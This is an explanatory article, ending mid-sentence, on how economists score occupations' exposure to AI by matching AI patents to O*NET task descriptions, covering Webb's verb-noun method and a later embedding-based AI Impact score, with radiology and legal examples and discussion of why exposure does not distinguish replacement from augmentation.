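# Measuring how exposed jobs are to AI by matching patents to tasks, and why a match does not show whether workers are replaced or augmented

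## What does it mean to say that a job is exposed to AI?

An occupation's exposure to AI is how much AI could perform or assist with its tasks, or how much inventors are aiming AI at those tasks. Economists express exposure as a score and use it to rank hundreds of occupations. To calculate some of these scores, researchers compare the text of AI patents with written descriptions of what people do at work, looking for activities that appear in both. The more an occupation's tasks resemble AI patents, the higher it scores. These patent-based scores show where inventors are directing their efforts, but not whether the inventions will put people out of work or help them do their jobs better.

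### Occupations as bundles of tasks

These scores rest on the idea that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and that technology acts on the tasks. The idea goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, in which Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked why workplaces that adopted computers also employed more college-educated people. Economists already called this pattern "skill-biased technical change", but that did not explain what computers do that makes graduates more useful. Autor, Levy and Murnane broke work into tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of them a computer could carry out.

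They answered that a computer can do a task if someone can write down the rules for it. They called such tasks routine, and their examples include monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. Nonroutine tasks are those that people can do without being able to state the rules. They argued that computers tend to make workers more valuable in these tasks. For example, a lawyer with a fast bibliographic search does better legal research. The same machine can therefore take over one part of a job and raise the value of another.

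To test this, they combined job descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government catalogue, with census and survey records of who held which job between 1960 and 1998. From the 1970s on, Americans put less labour into routine tasks and more into nonroutine analytic and interactive ones. The shift was concentrated in industries that were computerising quickly, and it was small in the 1960s, before computers spread. They estimated that changes in tasks could explain 60 percent of the relative shift in demand towards college graduates from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose names stayed the same, which is a good reason to study the tasks in a job as well as its title.

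The idea of sorting tasks has held up better than the rule for sorting them. Two of the 2003 examples of nonroutine work were driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque. Machines now do both because they learned from examples, without anyone writing out the rules. Autor and colleagues knew that such software was being developed but gave it little part in the computer revolution they were studying. Applying the task approach to AI therefore requires both a list of tasks and other evidence of which ones the technology can be applied to.

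### Where the descriptions of work come from

For the United States, the list of tasks comes from O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of nearly 1,000 occupations. Workers and occupation experts supply its information through questionnaires. Each occupation has its own task statements, usually a sentence long. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, have 30 of them by the count of Singulariki, a website that republishes the official data. One statement, in O*NET's *Occupation keyword search*, is to "perform or interpret the outcomes of diagnostic imaging procedures", including MRI, CT, mammography and several other kinds of scan. O*NET also lists communicating results to referring physicians, patients or families and, in its *Job Duties Custom List 29-1224.00*, recognising and treating complications such as oversedation or bleeding.

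The tasks in these statements make up very unequal shares of a job. If a researcher counted every statement equally, reading scans would make up one thirtieth of a radiologist's job. O*NET's *Task Ratings* file rates the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations. Relevance is, roughly, whether people in the job do the task at all. A researcher can use these ratings to give more weight to a task that radiologists perform all day than to one they perform a few times a year.

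Weights do not show how tasks depend on one another. Suppose a radiologist cannot finish a report without first speaking to the referring doctor. Software that halves the reading time will not halve the time it takes to finish the report. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) that all five data sources behind its ranking of occupations treat an occupation as a set of independent parts and leave out bottlenecks between them.

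### What a patent contains, and what it certifies

Earlier exposure scores relied on experts or paid online crowdworkers, who read descriptions of work and judged what machines could do. These judgments depend on what the raters know, and they go out of date. The theoretical sources that the Bureau of Labor Statistics used, for example, reflect AI as it stood no later than mid-2023. Patents are an attractive alternative because there are millions of them, each is dated, and the inventors know what their inventions are meant to do. Researchers can go back and compute a score for any year without running a new survey.

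Patents also follow a fairly standard format, which makes them convenient for text analysis. The title and abstract summarise the invention, and the description explains it in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it. The claims are numbered sentences that define what the patent protects. The drafting manual of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) calls them "the heart of a patent". Classification codes mark the technical field, such as C07H21/04 for nucleic acids, and researchers can use them to identify AI patents.

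The results depend on which of these parts a researcher compares with the tasks. Titles are short and leave a lot out, while descriptions are long and contain many irrelevant words. In an example from WIPO's *Chapter 5 Datafields*, part of a manual on patent analysis, a search for pigs returns farm animals, toy pigs, and pipeline-cleaning devices called pigs.

An inventor who wants protection in several countries has to seek it in each of them, so one invention can produce many patent documents. WIPO traces a method for assembling synthetic genomes through nine applications and 15 published documents, which form a patent family because they all descend from one first filing. A researcher who counts documents instead of families would count this invention 15 times. Patent applications also take time to become public. The inventors of this method first filed in December 2005, and the international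 application was published in February 2008. The filing date is the closest date in a patent to when the research was done, but outsiders learn it only on publication, so patent data are always missing some inventions from the latest couple of years, which is a real gap for a field that moves as fast as AI.

In countries where an examiner reviews the application, a patent certifies that the invention is new, useful, and not obvious to a person skilled in the field. Some countries register patents without this review. To count as useful, according to WIPO, an invention has to perform its stated function and bring some minimal benefit, but it need not be better than existing products or make commercial sense. In an example from WIPO's manual, an inventor finds that platinum keeps water from freezing and lines water pipes with it. The pipes would pass the usefulness test even if they cost far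 too much for anyone to install.

According to the USPTO, the US patent office, a patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from an invention, generally for 20 years from filing, but not the right to use it. The owner may be unable to use the invention if someone else's earlier patent covers part of it. Some companies take out patents mainly to keep competitors from copying a product. A patent on software that reads mammograms is therefore decent evidence that someone thought the idea was worth the fees, but a researcher has to find out elsewhere whether any hospital has bought the software.

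WIPO describes patent drafting as work that an inventor shares with a professional drafter, who often puts the inventive idea into words. The drafter aims for the broadest claims the law allows. Some of the wording that a researcher compares with a radiologist's tasks is therefore chosen for its legal reach, and a drafter who wants breadth has little reason to specify whether a doctor will still look at the scan.

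### Exposure, replacement and augmentation

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, give exposure an exact definition for a single workplace. They take the labour that the workplace used before the advance in AI and ask how much of it went into tasks that AI can now perform profitably:

exposure = labour in tasks that AI can now perform profitably ÷ labour in all tasks

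If the staff of a clinic work 1,000 hours a week and spend 200 of them on such tasks, the clinic's exposure is 0.2. Nobody has a complete list of these tasks, so researchers need a proxy. Acemoglu and colleagues used three existing scores, including one by the economist Michael Webb that is based on the overlap between AI patents and occupational tasks. A score of this kind is looser than the definition because it includes tasks that inventors are still working on, some of which AI cannot yet do at a profit and some of which it will only ever help workers do.

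AI replaces a worker in a task, or automates the task, when it does what the worker did, so that the task needs less human labour. AI augments a worker when it raises the value or output of the worker's labour while the worker keeps doing the work. For example, a patent might cover software that finds suspicious spots on chest scans. A hospital could let the software clear normal scans without a doctor looking at them, which would be replacement. It could instead have the software mark the spots for a radiologist who still reads every scan, which would be augmentation. The patent would match the same O*NET task in both cases and add the same amount to the radiologist's exposure score.

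Exposure therefore does not show whether AI will be good or bad for workers without an assumption about how people will use the technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that its exposure categories do not separate automation from augmentation, and that they do not estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or how many workers it will replace. The categories are also relative, so an occupation could be in the top group even if AI could do very little of its work.

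### Task, occupation and person

Even when a machine has clearly replaced somebody, "replaced" can mean three things: the machine has taken over human labour in a task, the occupation employs fewer people in total, or a particular person has lost their job. Radiology is an example of how much these outcomes can differ.

AI has begun to take over some of radiologists' tasks. Wu (2026) points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that earlier machines such as CT and MRI scanners gave radiologists more to look at, whereas AI can start to do the interpreting. AI systems now detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and some draft a preliminary interpretation. This does not always save labour, because it can also create new tasks. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News in *Can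 AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiology down in some ways, because somebody has to check which of its detections are real.

At the level of the occupation, the question is how many radiologists hospitals employ in total, and two forces pull on that number. The displacement effect is the fall in the labour needed per unit of output when a machine takes over a task. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when cheaper production leads buyers to want more output. Suppose ten radiologists each read 40 scans a day, 400 in all, and a new tool lets each of them read 50. Eight radiologists can now do the work of ten. If the lower cost leads doctors to order 500 scans a day, the hospital needs all ten again, and at 600 it has to hire two more. (Scan numbers can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population,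 and a simple headcount will not separate the causes.)

There is little sign so far that employment of radiologists is collapsing. About ten years ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. In an interview for Diagnostic Imaging's *Embracing the Potential of AI in Radiology* (2026), the physician Phillip Koo described rising imaging volumes and too few staff, and recommended AI as a way to cope. An official projection that Singulariki reproduces, since superseded, had employment of radiologists rising slightly from 28,200 in 2024 to 29,000 in 2034. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians. Technicians run the scanners and belong to a different occupation, so this shortage is weaker evidence about radiologists.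 It suggests that demand for scans is strong, which helps radiologists only as long as scans need radiologists. The "AI-native" practices in WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) claim to make each radiologist more efficient, and if they are right, the same number of scans will need fewer radiologists.

What happens to the person now in the job can differ from both. An occupation can shrink without dismissals if hospitals leave posts empty when people retire. It can also stay the same size while some workers lose their jobs to colleagues who work better with the new tools. Studies of exposure look at different levels, which is one reason they are hard to compare. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* reports that the headline studies find positive, negative and neutral effects on employment, and that some measure outcomes for firms and others for workers.

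Hinton's advice was for another group, people who had not yet entered the profession. It matters to them whether hospitals will still want someone who can read a scan once software reads most of them. Wu thinks hospitals will, arguing that a doctor cannot safely hand over a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

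## How does counting patents give an occupation an AI exposure score?

Acemoglu and colleagues used three exposure scores. Michael Webb developed the one based on patents while he was a doctoral student at Stanford. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) measured how often the activities in an occupation's task descriptions appear in the titles of AI patents. Many of the details below come from a May 2019 draft. Webb released a new version that November and last revised it in January 2020.

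The method relies on short phrases such as "diagnose disease", which can describe what a machine does as well as what a doctor does. Webb measured how common each phrase is among AI patents and gave that number to every occupation whose tasks contain a similar phrase. An occupation's score is a weighted average of these numbers.

### Choosing the patents

No classification code covers AI as a whole, so Webb searched the titles and abstracts in a Google patent database for "neural network", "deep learning", "supervised learning" and "reinforcement learning". The May draft also included "unsupervised learning" and "generative model". A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers, and deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the right answer, such as scans labelled with a diagnosis.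 In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, using feedback on how well it did.

The search in the May draft returned 16,485 AI patents. Webb counted each patent family once, by its earliest published document. For comparison, he collected 114,496 patents that mention robots and 1,371,026 that mention software, computers or programs but not chips or circuits, which is about 83 times the number of AI patents.

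These keywords name techniques, and an inventor can use a technique without mentioning it in the patent's title or abstract. For example, the count would miss software that spots tumours if the title and abstract called it only an image analysis system. The patents also come from an October 2017 copy of the database, so the scores don't reflect AI developed after that date, which was five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

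### From titles to verb-noun pairs

Webb used abstracts to find the patents but took the activities from the titles alone. He argued that a title tends to give an invention's main application, whereas the abstract, description and claims are full of technical detail unrelated to the tasks people do at work. He used a grammar-parsing program to extract each verb in a title along with its direct object. "A method for diagnosing food allergy" becomes (diagnose, allergy), and "Device for forecasting total power demand" becomes (forecast, demand). Webb dropped verbs such as "use" and "have" because they are too general to describe what an invention can do.

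This discards many patents, because their titles contain no verb with an object. The 16,485 titles produced only 8,264 pairs, about one for every two patents. "Methods and apparatus for reinforcement learning" yields nothing, which is reasonable because it names no use. But a title that ends in "voice recognition method" also yields nothing, although "method for recognising voices" would have given (recognise, voice), so whether an invention counts can depend on how its title is worded.

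### Deciding when two activities are similar

Webb ran the same program over the task descriptions in O*NET. The task "Interpret tests to diagnose patient's condition" gives the verb-noun pairs (interpret, test) and (diagnose, condition). Most occupations have between 20 and 40 pairs. Many of these pairs would never match a patent word for word, because O*NET uses general nouns and patents often use specific ones. A task description might say "animals" where a patent says "mammals", and a thesaurus would not connect the two because they are not synonyms.

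Webb solved this by grouping nouns with WordNet, a Princeton University database that arranges them in a tree from general to specific. For example, "economist" falls under "social scientist", which falls under "scientist", then "person", and so on up to "entity". Grouping nouns at the level of "person" turns both (recognise, economist) and (recognise, scientist) into (recognise, person), so they count as the same activity. Webb grouped the nouns at level 3, and higher-numbered levels are more specific.

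A more specific level loses more pairs, because general words don't belong to any group there. At level 5, Webb would have lost more than a quarter of the pairs from O*NET. A more general level keeps more pairs but puts unlike things in the same group, which produces false matches. For example, the method matches elevator installers, who weld steel rails to the walls of lift shafts, to robots that weld cars, even though a robot built for a production line is of no use in a lift shaft.

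Webb repeated the analysis at levels 2, 4 and 5 and found broadly the same patterns, although the AI pattern was weaker at level 5. This is more reassuring about averages over hundreds of occupations than about any single occupation, where one or two false matches can make up a good part of the score.

Webb grouped nouns but required verbs to be identical, so the method also misses true matches. For example, he found AI patents for searching through documents in lawsuits, which lawyers call discovery. Their titles used phrases like "providing electronic discovery", while the task description for lawyers has "review documents", so the method did not match them. Later researchers dealt with this by comparing the meaning of whole texts. Webb considered doing so but thought it would make the scores harder to inspect. With word pairs, anyone can look up which phrase gave an occupation its score.

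### The two formulas

The first formula measures how common an activity is in a technology's patents:

share(c, t) = f(c, t) ÷ F(t)

Here t is a technology (AI, software or robots) and c is a verb-noun pair after nouns are grouped. f(c, t) is the number of times that pair occurs in the titles of the technology's patents, and F(t) is the total count of all pairs in those titles. If pairs like (diagnose, condition) make up 0.1 percent of the pairs in AI patent titles, their share is 0.001, and every task that contains such a pair receives that number.

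The second formula averages the shares over an occupation:

Exposure(i, t) = Σ [w(k, i) × S(k, t)] ÷ Σ [w(k, i) × n(k)]

In this formula, i is the occupation, k is one of its tasks, and Σ means the sum over all its tasks. S(k, t) is the sum of the shares of the pairs in task k, and n(k) is the number of those pairs. The weight w(k, i) is the average of O*NET's ratings for how frequent, important and relevant the task is in that occupation, scaled so that an occupation's weights add up to one.

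Webb's own example is precision agriculture technicians, who use satellite positioning and sensors to help farmers manage their fields. O*NET lists 22 tasks for them, and he printed the scores for six. The table shortens the task descriptions and converts the shares to percentages. The last two columns show the parts of the second formula.

| Task | Weight | Pairs and their shares × 100 | Weight × sum of shares | Weight × number of pairs |
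|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop soil sampling grids or identify sampling sites | 0.050 | develop grid 0.050; identify site 0.234; test characteristic 0.084 | 0.018 | 0.150 |
| Document and maintain records | 0.049 | maintain record 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.049 |
| Analyse geospatial data to determine agricultural implications | 0.048 | analyse data 0.469; determine implication 0.837 | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Apply information to reduce environmental impacts | 0.048 | apply information 0.000; reduce impact 0.151 | 0.007 | 0.096 |
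| Install, calibrate or maintain sensors and controls | 0.045 | maintain sensor 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Identify areas in need of pesticide | 0.038 | identify area 0.234; analyse data 0.469; determine movement 0.502 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Total | 0.278 | | 0.134 | 0.550 |

Dividing 0.134 by 0.550 gives about 0.24, so the average pair in these six tasks belongs to a kind of activity that makes up about 0.24 percent of the pairs in AI patent titles. The occupation's full score also includes the other 16 tasks, which carry almost three quarters of the weight. It is probably lower than 0.24, since the scores in the May draft run only from 0 to about 0.2 on this scale.

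"Identify site" and "identify area" have the same share because their nouns belong to the same group. "Determine implication" has the highest share in the table, but 0.837 percent of 8,264 pairs is only about 70 pairs, and most of those patents will have nothing to do with soil or fertiliser. "Test characteristic" comes to about seven pairs, so some scores given to three decimal places are based on only a few patent titles.

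A task's influence also depends on how many pairs its description contains. The pesticide task has the lowest weight of the six, but it has three pairs and so makes up 21 percent of the average. Record-keeping has a higher weight but only one pair, so it makes up 9 percent. A wordy task description therefore counts for more than a short one, though its length is unrelated to how much time workers spend on the task. The parser also keeps only some of the words. From "Install, calibrate, or maintain sensors," it produces a pair for maintaining but none for installing or calibrating.

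An activity can have a zero in the table even if a few AI patents describe it. To save computing time, Webb scored only the most frequent pairs, which together account for 80 percent of all occurrences, and set the rest to zero. For AI, this left about 1,000 distinct pairs. Moving the cut-off to 70 or 90 percent barely changed his overall results.

### Lawyers and paralegals

To check the scores, Webb compared them with a 2017 study of lawyers by Dana Remus and Frank Levy. Remus and Levy had interviewed lawyers and computer scientists, obtained data on the hours law firms bill for each kind of work, and judged whether machine learning would have a light, moderate or strong impact on it. Webb could match eight of their categories to tasks in O*NET. The six rated "light", which included negotiation, legal writing and appearing in court, all had an AI score of zero. Of the two rated "moderate",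 legal analysis and strategy had a positive score, and document drafting had a score of zero.

If a score of zero counts as "light" and any higher score as "moderate", Webb's scores matched Remus and Levy's ratings in seven of the eight categories, which account for 95.4 percent of the hours. But a method that gave every legal task a zero would have matched six of the eight, so Webb's scores did better by only one category. The comparison also left out document review, the only category that Remus and Levy expected AI to affect strongly, because Webb had assigned the phrase "review documents" to drafting. He acknowledged that counting it as document review would have lowered the agreement.

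Automating document review could also affect paralegals and lawyers quite differently, because they do different tasks on the same cases. In *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?*, a Brookings Institution report that uses Webb's scores, Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019) expected AI to take over scanning and prediction tasks in law firms. They wrote that lawyers might still make the final decisions, while the number of paralegals and junior researchers could fall. Webb's method can in principle capture this difference because it scores tasks separately. But it is likely to understate the difference if its scores for document work are too low, as they are for lawyers.

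### What AI patents describe

The eight most frequent verbs in the titles of AI patents are recognise, predict, detect, identify, determine, control, generate and classify. Inventors were patenting ways to recognise speech and faces, predict traffic and prognoses, detect fraud and cancer, and control engines and power plants. The leading verbs in software patents include record, store and reproduce, while those in robot patents include clean, weld, move and carry.

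Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* sorts the AI verbs into perception, control and prediction, and describes prediction as central to decisions in well-paid office jobs. It also treats the full list of verbs and nouns as an "unusually well-grounded source of insight". That description fits the verbs, which were listed because they are frequent, but Webb chose the nouns by hand to illustrate a range of uses, so "recognise emotion" may be much rarer than its place in the list suggests.

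Before counting patents, Webb predicted what machine learning would be good at. It needs plenty of data, which exists for auditing a company's accounts but hardly at all for advising a student on research, since most of those conversations go unrecorded. It needs a goal that a computer can measure, such as energy efficiency, and leading a team has no such measure. It also needs a way to act on the world. An algorithm can send commands to other machines, but it cannot easily build the relationships that an executive recruiter depends on. The verbs in the patents fit these predictions well. They also reflect the period when the patents were written, since the examples of what AI could "generate" were images, ratings, warnings and recommendations, not essays or computer code.

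### Which occupations score high and low

In the May draft, the occupations with high AI scores include power plant operators, chemical engineers, logistics managers, fraud and credit analysts, political scientists and astronomers. Chief executives, baristas, fitness trainers, flight attendants, university professors and home health aides have low scores. The high-scoring jobs mostly involve monitoring systems or looking for patterns in data, while many of the low-scoring jobs involve dealing with people all day.

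Muro and colleagues published more of the numbers, using standardised scores in which zero is the average and one unit is a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely values spread. Of the 769 occupations they covered, 740 had at least one pair in common with an AI patent, so occupations differ mainly in how much exposure they have. Among broad occupational groups, average scores were highest in farming, fishing and forestry (1.48), followed by the sciences (1.19) and computing and mathematics (1.04). Factory production work scored 0.84, above business and finance at 0.64. Food preparation had the lowest average, at −0.92.

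Some similar occupations have very different scores. Computer programmers score 1.96 and web developers −0.07, while dental hygienists score 0.60 and dental assistants −0.79. The dental difference may be partly real, since hygienists examine patients and assistants mostly help the dentist. It is harder to believe that inventors in 2017 were aiming AI at programmers but not at web developers. With only 20 to 40 pairs per occupation, a few words in the task descriptions can change a score substantially. In an occupation with 20 equally weighted pairs, a single "determine implication" would add 0.04 on the scale of the worked example, about a fifth of the whole range. The scores are therefore more trustworthy for comparing large groups of occupations than for comparing two careers.

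### Exposure by wage, education, age and sex

Exposure to the three technologies differs most clearly by wage. Webb found that exposure to robots is highest in occupations with low average wages, and exposure to software is highest in those with middle wages. Exposure to AI rises with pay until around the 90th percentile, then falls. Chief executives are among the highly paid workers with low AI exposure scores.

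The pattern for software agrees with what Autor and colleagues had found about routine tasks. Software scores tend to be higher in occupations with a lot of routine work, both manual and clerical, and lower in those that rely on analysis or on managing people. AI scores, by contrast, tend to be high in analytical occupations, which involve interpreting information and thinking creatively. These tendencies are loose. For software, none of the four links between routineness and exposure accounted for more than about 12 percent of the variation between occupations.

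AI scores are also only weakly linked to high-skilled work. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, found a correlation of only 0.13 between Webb's AI score and an index of the cognitive abilities that 773 occupations require, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. This is partly because farm and factory production jobs, which pay much less than engineering, score high: AI patents include many ways to inspect products and control machinery.

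Muro and colleagues found that people with a bachelor's degree had the highest average exposure, at 0.21. The average was 0.15 for people with a graduate or professional degree, and between 0.00 and 0.04 for the groups with less than a bachelor's. These differences are small compared with those between occupations, because each education group contains people in hundreds of different jobs.

AI exposure is highest in mid-career. The average was −0.10 for workers aged 16 to 24, 0.13 for those aged 25 to 54, and 0.10 for those aged 55 to 64. The May draft puts the peak at about age 40 and attributes it partly to the education and experience that many exposed occupations require. Exposure to robots and software instead falls from the start of working life until about age 35, as young people move out of the jobs they tend to start in, and then stays fairly flat.

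Men work in more exposed occupations than women on average, with AI exposure scores of 0.22 for men and −0.06 for women. Webb found the same pattern at every age and for all three technologies. Women hold a large majority of jobs in health care support and personal care, which have low scores, while men hold most of the jobs in engineering, repair and construction. Webb left the explanation for the gap to further research.

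### What the score counts

An occupation's score measures how much of the patenting in a technology is aimed at the kinds of activity the occupation involves. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes it as the average percentage of AI-patent pairs that appear in the job's tasks. The scores used in the paper range from 0 to 1.49, with a mean of 0.42. They do not measure how much of a job a machine can do, so a score of 0.42 does not mean that AI can do 42 percent of the job, or even 0.42 percent. The range is much wider than in the May draft, so raw scores from different versions are not comparable.

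An occupation's score depends on the share of AI patents that match its tasks, not on how well the patented technology works. If one company patented a machine that does everything a proofreader does, and no other company patented a competing one, proofreading would be a tiny share of AI patents and the occupation's score would barely rise. Occupations in which people recognise faces would score high if 300 companies patented slightly different ways to do it, even if none were reliable enough to use.

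Because the scores are built from shares, they cannot show whether AI as a whole is becoming more important. If inventors doubled the number of AI patents for every activity, each pair's share and every occupation's score would stay the same. A high score for AI and a low one for software also does not mean that AI will affect the occupation more, because the two scores are based on shares of very different totals.

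Standardised scores are relative, like the Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories, and this is a problem for one of Muro and colleagues' conclusions. They put 18 percent of American jobs in a "high" exposure group, with standardised scores above 0.78, and inferred that only a relatively small part of the workforce stood to be heavily affected. But the 18 percent reflects how the scores are spread, not how much of those jobs AI can do.

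Webb pointed out that the score covers only direct effects on tasks. A railway company can replace a ticket inspector with a ticket barrier, but the barrier's patent may not match any of the inspector's tasks, because a barrier does not walk through the carriages and inspect tickets.

During 2019, Webb changed his emphasis when discussing what happens to workers. In May, he thought astronomers' high score probably reflected how useful AI is to them as a tool, and he warned readers not to take the results as a prediction of job losses. By November, after finding that employment and wages had fallen in occupations highly exposed to robots and software, he was describing the same kind of measure as "the exposure of tasks to automation".

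## What changes when language models match patents to tasks?

Later researchers used language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how people use words, to compare whole task descriptions with whole patent titles or abstracts. This method is less transparent than Webb's word pairs, but it finds matches that share no words and avoids some of his mistakes. It also introduces new ones, because two texts can be about the same subject without describing the same activity. Researchers still have to decide how similar two texts must be to match and what to count, and those choices can move an occupation far up or down a ranking.

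### Why matching words goes wrong

A program that compares spellings cannot tell a word's different senses apart. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The potential impact of AI innovations on US occupations*, give the example of "bank", which can mean a store of data or a financial institution. Webb's pairs have a related problem because they leave out the rest of the sentence. Meindl, Frank and Mendonça (2021), in *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution*, contrast diagnosing a patient's condition with diagnosing a machine's. Webb's method turns both into (diagnose, condition).

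Embeddings help with this. An embedding represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and a model learns to give similar lists to words that appear in similar surroundings. "Steer a car" and "drive the vehicle" therefore come out close together, although a word-matching program would find nothing in common. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

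Here a · b means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a drawn as an arrow. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Older models give each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. Combining the lists for all the words in a text ignores their order, so "data entry and analysis" looks much like "analysis of entry data", which is a different task. Newer models process the whole sentence at once. Sytsma and Sousa (2023) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Force*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that a mechanism called attention relates each word to every other word in the sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next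 to "financial".

### The AI Impact measure

Septiandri and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs used one of these newer models to build a score called AI Impact. They began with 74,875 US patents from 2015 to 2022 that a WIPO index classifies as AI, and kept the 24,758 that the index groups under core AI applications. They took 17,879 tasks in 759 occupations from O*NET, with a median of 20 tasks per occupation.

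Their model, Sentence-T5, had learned from 2 billion pairs of questions and answers on internet forums, and then from pairs of sentences whose meanings people had compared. It produced one embedding for each task and one for each patent's title and abstract. Septiandri and colleagues calculated the similarity of every task to every patent, about 443 million pairs in all, and kept only the highest value for each task:

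α(t) = the largest value of sim(t, p) over all patents p

Here t is a task, p is a patent and sim is cosine similarity. They called a task "impacted" if its α was above the 90th percentile, which means in the top tenth of all tasks. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that pass:

AI Impact(j) = number of tasks in occupation j with α(t) above the 90th percentile ÷ number of tasks in occupation j

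Cardiovascular technologists, who test patients' hearts and blood vessels, have the highest score. Sixteen of their 25 tasks are above the cut-off, so their score is 16 ÷ 25 = 0.64. Their closest match pairs the task of watching gauges and screens during cardiovascular imaging with a patent for analysing blood vessels in heart scans, with a similarity of 0.875. The other nine tasks add nothing to the score, even if some only just missed the cut-off. Unlike Webb, Septiandri and colleagues did not weight tasks by importance.

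The table gives a selection from the top twenty, with the title of the patent in each occupation's closest match.

| Rank | Occupation | Tasks above the cut-off | Score | Patent in the closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardiovascular technologists and technicians | 16 of 25 | 0.64 | Automated analysis of vasculature in coronary angiograms |
| 2 | Sound engineering technicians | 8 of 14 | 0.57 | Media capture and process system |
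| 4 | Air traffic controllers | 12 of 23 | 0.52 | Constraint processing as an alternative to flight management systems |
| 7 | Orthodontists | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | Patient-specific therapy planning support using patient matching |
| 16 | Radiologists | 7 of 17 | 0.41 | Systems and methods for integrating tomographic image reconstruction and radiomics using neural networks |
| 17 | Computer-controlled machine-tool operators | 11 of 27 | 0.41 | Registering collaborative configuration changes of a network element in a blockchain ledger |

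Pile-driver operators have the lowest score, followed by dredge operators. Most of the bottom twenty are manual jobs, but the group also includes insurance underwriters and proofreaders. Their low scores are surprising because their work consists of reading documents. One reason may be that patents up to 2022 rarely cover large language models. Septiandri and colleagues interpret the score as AI's potential for automation, and they built a separate score for augmentation.

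### A cut-off that always marks a tenth of tasks

Tasks above the 90th percentile count as impacted, so the measure will always mark a tenth of all tasks, about 1,790, however much or little AI can do. This would be true even if all the patents came from 1990. A score of 0.64 shows that cardiovascular technologists have more than six times the overall rate of close matches, not that AI can do, or even help with, 64 percent of their job.

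Septiandri and colleagues rejected the 95th percentile as too strict a cutoff because it would have left 55 percent of occupations with no impacted tasks. That is a reason to want more matches, but it does not show that the extra matches from a looser cutoff are correct.

A relative cut-off can also produce odd results over time. The preprint of the paper, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, ranks occupations on other sets of patents as well. With patents from 2010 to 2020, software developers come eighth and computer programmers twelfth. With two more years of patents, neither is in the top twenty. Adding patents can never make a task's nearest patent less similar, so if nothing else in the calculation changed, these occupations fell only because other tasks gained more and the cut-off rose. It would be a mistake to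 conclude that AI had become less relevant to programming in 2021 and 2022. (The published text still puts software developers at 47 percent, which would place them in the top ten of a table they do not appear in. The figure is probably left over from the earlier calculation.)

The score also depends on how finely O*NET divides a job. Septiandri and colleagues had 17 tasks for radiologists, while Singulariki counts 30. If the same seven tasks passed and the 13 additional ones did not, the radiologists' score would fall from 0.41 to 0.23 without any change in AI or radiology.

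The advantage of using only the nearest patent is that a single patent for a proofreading machine, which would barely raise Webb's score, is enough to mark every proofreading task it resembles. But one near patent counts as much as a thousand, so the measure cannot distinguish a task that hundreds of companies are working on from one that resembles a single patent. Septiandri and colleagues chose the maximum similarity because an average would include thousands of irrelevant patents. They could also have avoided this problem by counting the patents above a similarity cut-off, as other researchers have done.

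### Are the matches right?

Septiandri and colleagues argue that their method fixes Webb's errors. One of their examples is elevator installers, whom Webb's method had matched to car-welding robots. The only one of the installers' 20 tasks above the AI Impact cut-off is locating faults in brakes, motors and control systems. This result is sensible, but it is a weak test of the method because the false match in Webb's draft was with robot patents, while Septiandri and colleagues used AI patents. An occupation with 20 tasks would also have only about two above the cut-off on average.

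Septiandri and colleagues' examples of matches that Webb missed are less convincing. Webb's table gave a score of zero to two tasks of precision agriculture technicians, record-keeping and maintaining sensors, but Septiandri and colleagues found similar patents for both. The patent matched to record-keeping covers predicting the condition of soil and plants, and the one matched to maintaining sensors covers checking a vehicle's satellite position against its other sensors. Both are about the right subject, but neither describes keeping records or maintaining a sensor, so Webb's zeros may have been more accurate.

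The phrase "treatment plan" seems to cause the same problem as "bank", because it has two senses. A patent for planning radiotherapy correctly matches the work of radiation therapists, but it also matches the treatment plans that counsellors write for people with addictions, with a similarity of 0.80. Septiandri and colleagues instead present this as a benefit of reading whole abstracts, since one patent can now match occupations in several sectors.

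The ranking contains a similar mismatch for computer-controlled machine-tool operators. Their task is to change a machine's program and enter new specifications, while the patent covers recording changes to network equipment in a blockchain, a shared tamper-resistant ledger. Both involve changing settings on a computer. This pair has a higher similarity than those for the occupation's ten other impacted tasks.

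To check the matches, two of the researchers independently judged whether the patent was relevant to the task in 100 random pairs. Their agreement was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

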